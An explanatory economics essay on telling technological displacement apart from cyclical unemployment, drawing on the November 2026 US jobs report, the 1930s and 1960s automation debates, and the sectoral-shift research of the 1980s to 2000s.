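# Telling technological displacement from cyclical job loss in real time

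## Structural and cyclical job loss, and why they look alike at first

Cyclical job losses reverse once households and firms start spending again. Structural losses last because technology, trade or changing tastes have reduced the need for the work. The two call for different policies, and governments and central banks usually have to choose a response before they have enough data to tell which kind they face. Artificial intelligence has revived the question of how to tell them apart, but economists have argued over it since at least the 1930s.

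### The jobs report for November 2026

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) announced on December 4, 2026 that payrolls had shrunk by 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. It also cut its figures for the previous two months by a total of 78,000. Yet the unemployment rate fell from 4.1 to 4.0 percent. Economists disagreed about the release. In *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, Rainey (2026) reported that Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called it "awesomely strong", while Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called it "shockingly weak".

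The two headline numbers come from different surveys, one of employers and one of households, and the household figures explain the fall in unemployment. With few exceptions, BLS counts people as unemployed only if they have no job, are available for work and have looked for work in the past four weeks. The labor force is the employed plus the unemployed. *Welcome to the new zero* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the labor force shrank by 178,000 in November while employment rose by 22,000. The number of unemployed people therefore fell by about 200,000 to roughly 6.9 million, or 4.0 percent of the labor force of 170.5 million. People who retire, emigrate or give up looking are no longer counted in the labor force, so the rate can fall without any new jobs.

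Economists judge a monthly payroll figure against breakeven job growth, the number of jobs the economy must add in a month to hold the unemployment rate steady. Butcher, Fournier and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Labor Market When Population Is a Moving Target*, start from a trend level of payrolls:

trend payrolls = working-age population × trend participation rate × (1 − natural rate of unemployment) × survey adjustment

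The participation rate is the share of the working-age population in the labor force. The natural rate of unemployment is the rate that remains when demand is neither weak nor excessive. The last term is an adjustment that reconciles the two surveys. Breakeven is the change in this trend level from one month to the next. If the working-age population grows by 100,000 a month, 62 percent of people participate and the natural rate is 4 percent, breakeven without the adjustment is 100,000 × 0.62 × 0.96, or about 60,000 jobs. If participation also falls by two hundredths of a percentage point a month, that takes 55,000 people out of the labor force in a population of 275 million, and breakeven drops to about 7,000.

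*Break-even employment declines as unauthorized immigration outflows continue* (Cheremukhin, Wilson and Zhou) estimates that breakeven job growth in the United States peaked at about 250,000 a month in 2023, fell to roughly 10,000 by July 2025 and averaged about −3,000 over the rest of that year. Immigration accounts for most of the swing, and falling labor force participation, partly due to an aging population, added to it. A month of job losses is therefore a much weaker warning than it used to be. *Labor force growth, breakeven employment, and potential GDP growth* (Murray and Vidangos, 2026) links near-zero labor force growth to frequent months of job losses even in a healthy economy. Axios reported in *The labor market's new norm swings between job gains and losses* (2026) that Murray and Vidangos thought one-month falls as large as 100,000 would not be unusual in 2026.

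US states offer a partial check on this, because the populations of some have grown slowly for decades. In *Population Growth and Labor Market Fragility*, De Soyres, Fleck and colleagues (2026) found that the slowest-growing states lost jobs in about 40 percent of months, nearly twice the share in the fastest-growing states. Yet unemployment rose by similar amounts in both groups during recessions. The economists warn that their evidence does not show that the current labor market is sound.

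No one knows exactly what the breakeven rate of job growth is now, either. *Hiring Has Stalled. Why Is Unemployment Falling?* (Wolfers, 2026) collects estimates ranging from 77,000 jobs a month at the Kansas City Fed, through 5,000 among Federal Reserve Board staff, to slightly below zero at the Dallas Fed. Job growth averaged 47,000 a month from September to November, so the labor market is tightening by most of these estimates but loosening by the Kansas City Fed's. Because of sampling error, a monthly payroll change has to reach about 122,000 to be statistically significant, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), so a fall of 6,000 is indistinguishable from a modest gain.

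Breakeven can also make weak hiring look balanced, which makes displacement harder to detect. Cheremukhin, Wilson and Zhou use a rolling average of actual participation in their calculation, so the benchmark falls if people stop looking for work because employers have stopped hiring. They acknowledge that in real time it is hard to separate the effect of economic conditions on participation from other causes. Had participation stayed constant, their breakeven for late 2025 would have been about 30,000 jobs a month.

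The November figures support at least three accounts. Weinberg attributes them to a scarcity of workers. *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (CBS News, 2026) suggested that employers might be holding back because of high interest rates and inflation, which is a cyclical explanation. Andrew Husby of BNP Paribas, whom Rainey also quotes, described an economy in which productivity growth makes up for slow job growth, and technology could play a part in that.

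Wages can help distinguish a shrinking supply of labor from falling demand for it. Pay tends to rise when supply shrinks, because employers compete for workers, whereas employment and pay tend to weaken together when demand falls. *Model Perspectives on Supply and Demand Factors behind a Soft Labor Market* (Cascaldi-Garcia and Morales-Jimenez, 2026) uses this difference in one of its two models of the 2025 slowdown. Hourly pay rose 3 percent in the year to November 2026 while prices rose 3.7 percent, which fits poorly with a simple shortage of workers. But a recession and a wave of automation can both weaken demand for labor, so wages alone are not enough to distinguish them.

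### Cyclical, structural and technological job loss

Weak overall demand causes cyclical job loss, which reverses when demand recovers. For example, a restaurant drops its Monday shift because customers are saving money, and restores it when they return. Structural job loss comes from a lasting change in the work people will pay for, caused by technology, trade or tastes, and a recovery in demand does not reverse it. Technological displacement is structural job loss, or hiring that no longer happens, because machines or software do the work. It includes clerks who lose their jobs to software and those the firm would otherwise have hired.

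"Structural" describes the job, and the worker who lost it may still find other employment within weeks. Economists also recognize frictional unemployment, the time people spend between jobs even in a healthy labor market. Frictional and structural unemployment together make up the natural rate of unemployment.

A layoff can have both structural and cyclical causes. Suppose a firm has ten invoice clerks and could buy software that does the work of six. In a good year, the manager puts off buying it because the changeover would disrupt a busy office and dismissals would be expensive and damage goodwill. Then orders fall, leaving fewer invoices to process, and the firm lays off six clerks. When orders recover, it buys the software and rehires nobody. The recession triggered the layoffs, but they became permanent because of the software. If a survey had asked the manager for the reason at the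 time of the layoffs, "weak orders" would have been an honest answer.

An economist who classified those six jobs as cyclical losses would have been right about the timing but wrong about the recovery. A job loss is cyclical if the job returns when demand does, which can't be known on the day the worker leaves. Better layoff records would help, but they could not show whether the job will return.

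### Displacement without layoffs

Unemployment can also rise when nobody loses a job who would not have lost it anyway. Let *u* be the unemployment rate, *s* the separation rate (here, the share of employed people who become unemployed in a month) and *f* the job-finding rate (the share of unemployed people who move into work in a month). Ignore, for now, people who enter or leave the labor force. Each month a fraction *s*(1 − *u*) of the labor force becomes unemployed and a fraction *fu* finds work. Unemployment settles where the two flows are equal, which gives the steady-state formula:

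*u* = *s* / (*s* + *f*)

With a monthly separation rate *s* of 1.5 percent and a job-finding rate *f* of 30 percent, unemployment is 0.015 / 0.315, or about 4.8 percent. If *f* drops to 25 percent and *s* doesn't change, unemployment rises to 0.015 / 0.265, or about 5.7 percent. The rate reaches 5.0 percent after one month and 5.5 percent after six, so most of the rise comes quickly. In the US labor force, the full increase is about 1.5 million people. To produce the same rise through layoffs alone, employers would have to increase separations by a fifth, from 1.5 to 1.8 percent a month.

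Displacement can appear as missing hires. A firm that automates some of its work can let its staff shrink through resignations and retirements, without laying anyone off. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 3.2 million of the 7.1 million unemployed Americans in October 2026 had lost a job or finished a temporary one. Almost as many, 3.1 million, were entering the labor force for the first time or returning to it. Layoff data leave out this second group, and recent research on payroll records finds that much of the adjustment happens through hiring.

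A recession lowers the job-finding rate too, because employers who fear weak sales often freeze hiring before they dismiss anyone. In November 2026, 28 percent of unemployed people had been out of work for 27 weeks or more. Lichtenberg reports that Laura Ullrich of the Indeed Hiring Lab called this the highest share outside a recession since 1950. The figure is good evidence that many people are taking a long time to find a job, but not of why. The formula also omits people who stop looking for work, so displacement that pushes them out of the labor force may not raise measured unemployment.

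### Vacancies and the Beveridge curve

The job-finding rate can fall because employers offer fewer jobs or because unemployed people are a worse match for the jobs on offer. Economists try to separate these cases with the Beveridge curve, which plots the vacancy rate against the unemployment rate. The curve slopes downward because people find work faster when there are more vacancies per unemployed person, a ratio called market tightness.

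In a recession, employers withdraw vacancies, so there are fewer openings per unemployed worker and people take longer to find work. The economy moves along the Beveridge curve toward fewer vacancies and higher unemployment. When the curve shifts outward, unemployment is higher at the same vacancy rate. This could happen if hospitals in one region were short of nurses while factories in another were laying off machinists. Economists usually treat movement along the curve as cyclical and an outward shift as structural.

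That reading has often misled economists. One reason to expect this is that an employer who hands work to software may never post a vacancy. Fewer vacancies and slower job finding then move the economy along the Beveridge curve, much as a recession would.

### Where the figures come from

Six kinds of data carry most of the argument in the United States. BLS runs or sponsors the three surveys.

| Source | What it records | Main limitation |
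|---|---|---|
| Household survey (Current Population Survey) | Whether people in about 60,000 eligible households are working, looking for work or neither | Small sample: a monthly change in employment is significant only at about 650,000 |
| Payroll survey (Current Employment Statistics) | Jobs, hours and pay at about 119,000 businesses and government agencies | Gives industries, not occupations, and first estimates change later |
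| Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS) | Employers' vacancies, hires, quits and layoffs | No detail by occupation |
| Unemployment insurance tax records | Nearly complete counts of jobs, from employers' filings | Available only after months of delay |
| Private payroll data | Pay records of individual workers, from companies that process payrolls | Covers only those companies' clients |
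| Job-posting data | Online advertisements, by date and occupation | An advertisement is not a hire, and not every hire starts with one |

Each year, BLS adjusts its payroll survey estimates to match the tax records, in what it calls the benchmark revision. None of the six sources records why an employer decided not to hire.

### A false alarm and a missed break

Suppose unemployment has just risen from 4.8 to 5.7 percent, as in the example above, and a central bank has to set interest rates. If the rise is cyclical, the natural rate of unemployment is still 4.8 percent, and a rate cut can help bring 1.5 million people back into work. If the rise is structural and the natural rate has gone up to 5.7 percent, the same cut will mainly raise prices.

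A false alarm occurs when economists mistake weak demand for a structural break, a lasting change in the process behind the data. The central bank then keeps interest rates too high, and the government may pay to retrain people whose old jobs would have returned. Unemployment lasts longer than it needed to, and some people lose skills or stop looking for work, so the wrong diagnosis can become partly true.

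If officials mistake a lasting loss of jobs for a temporary one, they stimulate demand for work that employers no longer need people to do, and risk inflation. Workers wait for a recall that never comes, and help with changing occupation starts late, perhaps after their unemployment benefits have run out. The amount of evidence required before acting should depend on how much harm a measure would do if the alarm proved false. Collecting better data on displaced workers would do little harm, but holding interest rates too high for a year would do a great deal.

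The Federal Reserve has already faced a version of this problem. In January 2026, Fed governor Christopher Waller called the labor market weak and fragile and argued for rate cuts. By April, according to GSFM's *Average Monthly Potential Labor Force Growth By Year* (2026), he was ready to support leaving rates alone for the time being, arguing that slower immigration and an aging population had kept the labor force flat. Whether that was the right decision depends partly on how many of the missing workers had retired or left the country, and how many had given up on finding a job.

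## The automation scares of the 1930s and 1960s

### Output per worker in the Depression

John Maynard Keynes popularized the phrase "technological unemployment" in his 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*. He meant unemployment caused by labor-saving methods "outrunning the pace at which we can find new uses for labour", and he expected it to pass. By 1933 about a quarter of the US labor force was out of work, and many Americans partly blamed machines.

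In 1935 the Works Progress Administration (WPA), the federal agency that ran job programs for the unemployed, set up a National Research Project under the economist David Weintraub to study the matter. His staff measured output per worker in one industry after another and compared it with employment. The two are linked by an identity:

employment = output / output per worker

Suppose a mill makes 1,000 tons of steel a year with 100 workers. The Depression cuts its sales to 720 tons, and new machinery raises output per worker from 10 tons to 12, so the mill now needs 60 workers. With the old sales and the new machines it would have needed 83, so an investigator might blame technology for 17 of the 40 lost jobs. With the new sales and the old machines it would have needed 72, so the investigator might also blame weak demand for 28. The two estimates add up to more than 40, and neither is enough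 to predict how many workers the mill will need later. If sales rise to 1,200 tons, it will need 100 workers again, even with the new machines.

Technology and demand also affect each other. Machines can lower prices and so raise sales. A slump can raise measured productivity if firms close their least efficient plants first, or lower it if they keep idle staff. Weintraub could not separate the effects of technology from those of collapsed demand without knowing how much industry would have sold in a healthy economy, which nobody could observe in the 1930s.

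He did estimate that output in 1937 would have to be about a fifth higher than in 1929 to bring unemployment back to its 1929 level, because productivity and the labor force had both grown. His estimate was a forerunner of today's breakeven job growth. Officials could use it to work out how much growth they needed, but not why growth had fallen short.

Wartime spending then supplied the demand. Unemployment fell to 1.2 percent in 1944, according to lectures by Robert Solow of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reprinted in the U.S. Congress' *1965 Manpower Report of the President* (1965). The 1944 figure alone proves little, because the armed forces had taken more than 11 million people out of the civilian labor market. The better evidence is that unemployment averaged only 4 percent from 1947 to 1953, after most of them had returned. Machines had certainly cost some people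 their jobs in the 1930s, but they had not eliminated the need for a quarter of the labor force.

### The dispute over unemployment after 1957

Unemployment averaged 5.5 percent from 1954 to 1963, and it was higher at business cycle peaks than it had been at earlier peaks. In early 1961, with the rate near 7 percent, Federal Reserve chairman William McChesney Martin told Congress that unemployment was largely structural. Time's *The Economy* reported that he blamed technological shifts, which he thought had fallen hardest on less skilled workers in farming, mining, transportation and manufacturing. Walter Heller, who chaired President Kennedy's Council of Economic Advisers, and Arthur Burns, who had chaired it under President Eisenhower, both blamed poor business. According to Time's *State of Business*, Burns expected unemployment to drop to 4 percent within 15 to 18 months if the economy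 recovered well.

People who feared automation could cite large numbers. Commentary's *Automation and the State* relied on a BLS estimate that technology had eliminated more than a million manufacturing jobs between 1953 and 1959. It added that government jobs, government purchases and nonprofit institutions accounted for 81 percent of the growth in nonfarm employment from 1957 to 1963. Neither figure proves that automation was raising unemployment, because displaced factory workers may find other jobs, and private employers also hire slowly when their customers are not spending. The alarm peaked with the Ad Hoc Committee's *The Triple Revolution* (1964), in which a group of academics and activists warned that Black unemployment was unlikely to fall much because of "cybernation", their word for automation by computer.

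Charles Killingsworth, a labor economist at Michigan State University, made a more careful structural case. *Structural unemployment without quotation marks* (Killingsworth, 1979) later summarized his argument that new technology and the shift from farming to fields such as education, health care and research had "twisted" the demand for labor away from poorly educated workers and toward well-educated ones, and that the labor force was adapting too slowly. His main evidence was unemployment among men by years of schooling. Between April 1950 and March 1962, the rate rose for men with 12 years of school or less but fell from 2.2 to 1.4 percent for college graduates.

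Solow answered by adding a year in the middle.

| Unemployment rate (percent) | April 1950 | March 1957 | March 1962 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 6.2 | 4.1 | 6.0 |
| College graduates | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Graduates' rate as a percentage of the overall rate | 35 | 15 | 23 |

Graduates did pull ahead over the whole period, as Killingsworth maintained. But they had made all of that gain by 1957 and lost some of it over the next five years, when the unemployment in dispute appeared. Solow also warned that the 1950 figures came from a different source and might not be comparable. A twist in demand may well have occurred, but it is a poor explanation for the rise in unemployment after 1957.

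The Council's explanation was "fiscal drag", in which income tax revenue grew faster than government spending in each recovery and drained away purchasing power before the economy reached full employment. Its remedy was a large tax cut, and it made its fullest case for one in Heller's (1963) testimony, *Statement Before the Subcommittee on Employment and Manpower*. In passages that Killingsworth later read back to Congress, the Council predicted that the cut would lower unemployment to 4 percent. It expected the sharpest declines among teenagers, Black workers and the less skilled.

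Killingsworth supported the tax cut too. He expected it to lower unemployment to perhaps a little below 5 percent, at which point employers would run short of highly trained workers. So the two sides disagreed over roughly one percentage point of unemployment, or 750,000 people, and over how much to spend on retraining and other structural remedies in the meantime.

### Had unemployment become more concentrated?

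James Knowles and Edward Kalachek tested the structural explanation in a 1961 study for Congress's Joint Economic Committee. Laborers always suffer more than clerks in a slump, so a high rate among laborers proves nothing. The economists had to find out whether it was higher than usual for the state of the economy. For each industry and occupation *i*, they used the years 1948 to 1957 to estimate a line:

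*uᵢ* = *aᵢ* + *bᵢU*

Here *uᵢ* is the group's unemployment rate, *U* is the overall rate, and *bᵢ* is how many points the group's rate usually rises when the overall rate rises by one point. The line gives an expected rate for each group in a later year. If automation had begun displacing manual and factory workers faster, their actual rates should have exceeded the expected ones. The original study made the comparison for 1960, and Kalachek and the Council later extended it to 1962.

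| Group | Usual rise when overall unemployment rises 1 point | Rise from 1957 to 1962, compared with the expected rise (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled manual workers | 1.26 | As expected |
| Semiskilled workers | 1.76 | 0.4 lower |
| Unskilled laborers | 2.56 | 0.4 higher |
| Durable-goods manufacturing | 1.65 | 0.5 lower |
| Mining | 1.70 | 0.5 higher |
| Construction | 1.84 | 0.5 higher |
| Wholesale and retail trade | Under 1 | 1.0 higher |

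Manufacturing, the industry at the center of the automation scare, did better than expected. The largest surprises were in trade and finance, which few people had thought vulnerable.

Killingsworth objected that nobody on his side had claimed a sudden change in mid-1957; he had described a gradual one since the war. The objection has some force, because a twist already under way between 1948 and 1957 would have affected the estimated lines and therefore the expected rates. Kalachek also ran a version that allowed each group's rate to drift over time. Among the occupations, he found a statistically significant upward drift only for farm laborers, and among the industries, only for agriculture, construction and finance. This version is a fairer test of Killingsworth's thesis, although a slow drift is hard to detect with little more than a dozen yearly observations.

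A deeper problem with using *U* to measure demand is that the overall rate includes any structural unemployment. If technology had raised unemployment in many groups at once, roughly in proportion to their usual swings, the method would have attributed the whole increase to weak demand.

The official categories could also hide displacement. The survey assigned unemployed people to the industry of their last job, so a machinist who lost his job to automation and then worked a busy season in a shop would count as an unemployed retail worker when that work ended. Solow raised this possibility himself, and it might explain the odd result for trade. He reasoned that structural unemployment hidden in trade would fall slowly in a recovery. From 1961 to 1962 the unemployment rate in trade fell by 0.9 points, slightly less than the nearly 1.1 points that past experience suggested, but the rate for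 sales workers fell by more than expected. This is at most faint support for the structural view. Killingsworth doubted that the broad occupational categories were useful for any purpose. Task-based automation forecasts made since 2013 partly address this problem.

Solow did find one lasting change. After he allowed for current and past unemployment, the share of unemployed people out of work for more than 26 weeks still rose by about 0.2 percentage points a year. By the end of 1963 this amounted to about 120,000 people out of 4 million unemployed. He called the number small for the economy but "far from trivial" as a measure of human pain.

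### Help-wanted advertisements, regions and other countries

Solow wanted to compare unemployment with vacancies, but the United States had no vacancy statistics. The closest substitute was a count of help-wanted advertisements in one newspaper in each of 33 labor markets, which together held 44 percent of nonfarm employment. Plotted against unemployment, the counts formed a downward-sloping curve with no visible outward shift. This was a crude Beveridge curve, which Solow called "very unsatisfactory". Economists argued over better-measured versions in 2010 and 2022. Killingsworth told the U.S. Congress in 1965 that pilot vacancy surveys were finding worse shortages in some occupations than many people had expected.

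Edward Denison, working for the Committee for Economic Development, compared the geography of unemployment in the censuses of April 1950 and April 1960. National unemployment was the same in both, after an adjustment for a change in definitions, so he could see whether the same amount of unemployment had become more concentrated. He found that it had spread more evenly, both across states and across 149 metropolitan areas. This is evidence against a growing mismatch between where workers lived and where the jobs were, but workers could still have had the wrong skills for the jobs in their own city.

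The strongest evidence before 1964 came from abroad. In the 1950s many Danes had called their country's unemployment structural, and the government had tried training programs and incentives for rural industry with little success. Better terms of trade then allowed the government to expand demand. Insured unemployment fell from 7.1 percent in 1958 to 1.5 percent in 1962, and the rate among unskilled workers fell from 13.5 percent in spring 1957 to 2.6 percent in autumn 1962. In Australia unemployment halved between September 1961 and October 1963, and talk of a hard core of structural unemployment faded. Neither country was much like the United States, but in both, observers had mistaken a long period of weak demand for structural change.

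### The 1964 tax cut

Congress passed the tax cut in early 1964, when unemployment was 5.4 percent. The government eventually gave up about $13 billion a year in revenue. The cut was the closest the dispute came to an experiment, because both sides had put their predictions on record beforehand.

The two sides first checked their predictions against results at congressional hearings in April 1965, and they drew opposite conclusions from the same year. Otto Eckstein, a member of the Council, testified that employment had risen by 1.7 million, with gains of almost 4 percent for teenagers and almost 11 percent for unskilled workers outside farming. Killingsworth looked at unemployment rates instead. The overall rate had fallen only to 4.8 percent in the first quarter of 1965, less than halfway to the Council's target. Teenage unemployment was 14.5 percent, the same as a year earlier, because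 more teenagers had jobs but more were also looking for work. The Black unemployment rate had fallen, but relative to the white rate it had risen from 205 to 210 percent.

At that point Killingsworth's forecast was more accurate. He added that almost all informed observers expected unemployment to rise later in the year, and the Council itself was predicting an average of about 5 percent. Instead the rate fell to 4.1 percent by the end of 1965 and reached a low of 3.3 percent in early 1969.

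In August 1964 President Johnson signed the law that created the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress. Only two of its fourteen members were economists, The New York Review of Books noted, and one of those was Solow. By the time the Commission reported in February 1966, unemployment had fallen to 3.8 percent, according to the Conversable Economist (2014). *Technology and the American Economy* (1966) concluded that faster technological progress had not caused the high unemployment of the preceding years, and that demand had grown too slowly to absorb both rising productivity and a growing labor force. The commissioners accepted that technology destroys particular jobs and recommended public employment for people who could not find work even in a good economy.

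### Killingsworth's reply

Killingsworth argued that his opponents had credited the tax cut with the entire fall in unemployment that followed it. He estimated that three other changes explained 1.6 points of the 2.1-point fall between early 1964 and 1969. The Vietnam War accounted for 0.9 points, because the draft took young men out of the civilian labor force and led others to enroll in college. Another 0.5 points came from counting people in certain government work programs as employed, beginning in 1965, and from the growth of those programs. A change of definition in 1967 accounted for the remaining 0.2 points. Without these changes, he concluded, unemployment would have fallen only to about 4.9 percent, almost exactly the level he had predicted.

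Killingsworth was right to correct for the changes in definition, and right that the decline to 3.3 percent does not measure the effect of a tax cut. The rest of his calculation is weaker. It leaves only half a point for ordinary growth in demand over five years, yet by his own figures unemployment fell by 0.6 points in the first year, before the war had drawn off many workers. Drafting an employed man lowers unemployment only if an unemployed person takes his place, and such replacement is hard to reconcile with the idea that the unemployed lacked the skills employers needed. Killingsworth could have replied that many draftees were young and poorly educated, so the army was removing the kind of workers for whom demand had fallen.

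He also pointed out that defense industries created about half of the new blue-collar jobs between 1965 and 1968. That undermines the claim that tax cuts alone created the jobs, but military orders also add to demand. If those orders led factories to hire less skilled people, those people were already employable.

His prediction of inflationary bottlenecks was more accurate, but inflation picked up at an unemployment rate closer to the Council's 4 percent than to the 5 percent he had expected. Consumer prices rose by less than 2 percent in 1965, which ended with unemployment near 4 percent, and by more than 5 percent in 1969. This inflation need not have come from a shortage of educated workers, since a general excess of demand can also cause inflation.

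Killingsworth's argument about discouraged workers, who have given up looking for a job, has held up best. In 1965 he estimated that official figures understated Black unemployment by at least half, and that the true rate was about three times the white rate. Solow accepted the general problem and cited an estimate by Thomas Dernburg of Oberlin College that unemployment in 1962 would have been 9.5 percent if discouraged workers were included. Killingsworth also reported that employment of less-educated men fell between 1965 and 1969 despite the boom. Some of that fall must reflect the retirement of older men who had left school early, so it does not measure displacement. But it is a reason not to treat the low unemployment of 1969 as proof that everyone had been absorbed.

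### What a forecaster could have known in 1961

In 1961 a forecaster could reasonably have said that most of the excess unemployment was cyclical. The Knowles and Kalachek study and the index of newspaper advertisements were both available and pointed toward weak demand, and Denmark's unemployment had fallen to 2.1 percent the year before. But nobody could have known whether shortages would stop the recovery when unemployment reached 5 percent or 4 percent. Even in 1964 Solow wrote that nobody could honestly claim to know, since unemployment had not been as low as 4 percent for almost seven years.

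The next two years of data would have made the forecaster less confident in the correct answer. In 1962 the Council predicted 4 percent unemployment by mid-1963, but the actual rate was 5.6 percent. Killingsworth called the Council's persistence a "triumph of faith over experience". But the Council's diagnosis implied low unemployment only if demand grew fast enough, and it had not. Productivity figures also misled people. Early estimates had output per hour growing by 3.6 percent a year from 1959 to 1962, which seemed to show automation spreading. In March 1964 BLS revised the figure to 2.9 percent, which eliminated the apparent acceleration.

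Policymakers did not have to settle the dispute before they acted. Unemployment was near 7 percent in 1961, and even on Killingsworth's account, stronger demand could have lowered it by about two points. The two diagnoses would have implied different policies only once unemployment fell below 5 percent.

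## Uneven job losses across industries as evidence, 1982 to 2012

### Lilien's measure of dispersion

The economists who argued over automation in the 1960s compared unemployment rates across industries. In *Sectoral Shifts and Cyclical Unemployment* (1982), David Lilien instead compared how fast industries were gaining or losing jobs, and argued that much of the unemployment of the 1970s came from workers moving between sectors. If demand shifts from steel to health care, a laid-off steelworker may need months to find a job in a growing industry, so unemployment rises even though total demand for workers is unchanged. According to *Cyclical Unemployment* (Abraham and Katz, 1986), Lilien attributed half or more of the postwar cyclical variation in unemployment to such shifts, and his evidence was widely accepted. On his account, stimulating demand could do little to reduce that part of unemployment.

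He measured the shifts by the dispersion of employment growth:

σ = √[ Σ *wᵢ* (*gᵢ* − *g*)² ]

Here *wᵢ* is industry *i*'s share of all jobs, *gᵢ* is its employment growth over the year, and *g* is the growth of total employment. If every industry grows at the same rate, σ is zero. It rises as their growth rates diverge, whether the cause is automation, imports, oil prices or anything else.

Lilien calculated σ, the dispersion of employment growth rates, across 11 broad sectors and found that it was high when unemployment was high. Abraham and Katz re-estimated his equation for 1949 to 1980, when σ averaged 2.5 percent. A σ one percentage point higher was associated with unemployment about 0.56 percentage points higher in the same year, after controlling for the previous year's unemployment and unexpected changes in the money supply. Lilien had included the money supply variable to remove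 the influence of demand.

### How weak demand also raises dispersion

Abraham and Katz objected that industries differ in how sharply they respond to the business cycle. People can put off buying a car more easily than seeing a doctor, so a slump hits carmakers harder than hospitals.

Suppose all industries grew at the same rate last year. This year demand falls everywhere. An industry with 30 percent of the jobs shrinks by 6 percent, and the rest of the economy shrinks by 1 percent. Total employment falls by 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.5 percent. The first industry is 3.5 points below the total and the rest is 1.5 points above it, so

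σ = √(0.3 × 3.5² + 0.7 × 1.5²) = √5.25 ≈ 2.3 percent

Dispersion has risen from zero to 2.3 percent without any structural change. With the coefficient above, Lilien's equation would associate this rise with about 1.3 percentage points of unemployment, which he would have attributed to reallocation.

This example doesn't fully explain his result. If the first industry grew by 6 percent in the recovery and the rest by 1 percent, σ would again be 2.3 percent, so dispersion would be as high in good years as in bad ones. Abraham and Katz therefore offered two reasons why it would be higher in downturns.

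The industries most sensitive to the cycle also tend to grow more slowly in the long run. For example, an economy might be split equally between services, where jobs normally grow 3 percent a year, and manufacturing, where they normally grow 1 percent. If output growth is one point below trend, job growth falls by half a point in services and by a point and a half in manufacturing.

| | Output growth 3 points below trend | Output growth on trend | Output growth 1 point above trend |
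|---|---|---|---|
| Job growth in services (percent) | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Job growth in manufacturing (percent) | −3.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Dispersion, σ (percent) | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

When slower-growing sectors are also more sensitive to the business cycle, a slump widens the gap between sectors' growth rates and a boom narrows it. Slower-growing sectors did tend to be more sensitive in the US data, where the correlation between trend growth and cyclical sensitivity across the 11 sectors was about −0.5. Growth rates are also more uneven in downturns than in recoveries because hiring costs employers more than firing, so sensitive industries cut jobs quickly and rebuild slowly.

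The dispersion of employment growth across industries (σ) rises with unemployment whether demand is moving between industries or falling in all of them. Lilien's control for demand was not enough to support his interpretation, because money growth captures only some of the reasons that people and firms cut spending, and the others would still affect σ.

### The vacancy test

Abraham and Katz used job vacancies to tell the two explanations apart. The Beveridge curve implies that vacancies should rise with σ if demand is moving between sectors, as Lilien thought, and fall as σ rises if demand is weak overall.

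The United States still had no national vacancy survey, so they replaced unemployment in Lilien's equation with the Conference Board's index of help-wanted advertisements in 51 big-city newspapers, divided by total payroll employment. The coefficient on σ was −8.7, with a standard error of 2.0. In a year when σ was one standard deviation higher, unemployment was about 0.7 percentage points higher and the advertising index about 9 percent lower.

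Newspaper advertisements are a crude substitute for vacancies, as Solow complained in the 1960s. This index could have misled the economists if factories advertised more than service firms, because a shift from factories to services would then have raised true vacancies without raising advertisements. But manufacturers placed only 14 percent of the advertisements in 12 cities in 1975, when they had 24 percent of national employment, so any bias probably ran the other way. In Minneapolis and St. Paul, which had monthly counts of actual job openings for 1972 to 1981, advertising rose about 9 percent when the vacancy rate rose 10 percent. In Britain, which had national vacancy figures, σ was also positively related to unemployment and negatively related to vacancies between 1961 and 1981.

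These results are strong evidence against Lilien's thesis, but weaker evidence against technological displacement. Abraham and Katz defined a sectoral shift as one that leaves the total demand for labor unchanged, so that openings in one sector balance losses in another. Automation may create no such openings, at least not soon, and the test would then classify the losses as weak demand. Abraham and Katz acknowledged the related problem that workers who lose their jobs in a sectoral shift spend less, which can itself reduce demand and hold vacancies down.

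Lilien's interpretation went unanswered for about two years. Abraham and Katz's working paper of the same title (1984) already contained the main objection. They also removed the influence of demand from a measure of sectoral shifts and found that the shifts then played no important role in the cycle. In *Sectoral Shifts and Cyclical Unemployment Reconsidered*, Lael Brainard and David Cutler later measured shifts by the spread of stock returns across industries, since investors mark down an industry's shares when they think its prospects have worsened relative to others. They found that reallocation explained about 40 percent of unemployment on average, but that cyclical shocks better explained much of the change in unemployment over time. Workers changing industries may therefore account for a good deal of ordinary unemployment without explaining why the rate jumps in a recession.

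To measure reallocation better, George Neumann and Robert Topel proposed in 1991 using only slow changes in each industry's share of employment, which filters out the business cycle but requires years of data. Later work replaced employment growth with other quantities. For example, the sectoral mismatch index uses market tightness, and *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026) uses individual workers' chances of finding a job.

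### The jobless recovery after 2001

After the recessions of the 1970s and early 1980s, employment began to grow within about six months of output. After 1991 the delay was much longer, and economists started to speak of jobless recoveries. Jaimovich and Siu (2012), in *The Trend is the Cycle*, measured the change using employment and output per person aged 16 and over. They counted months from the trough, the month in which the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) judges a recession to have ended.

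| Year the recession ended | 1970 | 1975 | 1982 | 1991 | 2001 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months until employment began to rise | 6 | 4 | 2 | 18 | 23 | 23 |
| Months until employment regained half its loss | 27 | 23 | 10 | 38 | Not before the next recession | Not by the end of 2011 |
| Months until output regained half its loss | 7 | 10 | 5 | 9 | 3 | 15 |

A shortage of jobs explains only part of the decline in workers per person. Labor force participation peaked in 2000, and a population that is aging or staying in school longer will have fewer workers per person even in a healthy economy. But the total number of jobs also fell after 2001, and it was still falling in mid-2003, when output was 4.5 percent above its low point.

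In *Has Structural Change Contributed to a Jobless Recovery?*, announced on August 28, 2003, New York Fed economists Erica Groshen and Simon Potter argued that most of the lost jobs had gone for good. Workers had to find new positions in different firms and industries, so hiring was slower, because employers take longer to create a job than to recall someone to an old one.

Groshen and Potter sorted about 70 industries by the direction of their job growth in the recession and in the first 12 months of recovery. General building contractors lost jobs in the recession of the early 1980s and regained them afterwards, so they were classed as cyclical. Oil and gas extraction gained jobs in the recession and lost them in the recovery, and also counted as cyclical. Railroads lost jobs in both periods and securities brokers gained in both, so both were structural. The structural industries' combined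 share of total employment was 51 percent in both the mid-1970s and the early 1980s, 57 percent in 1990–91, and 79 percent in 2001.

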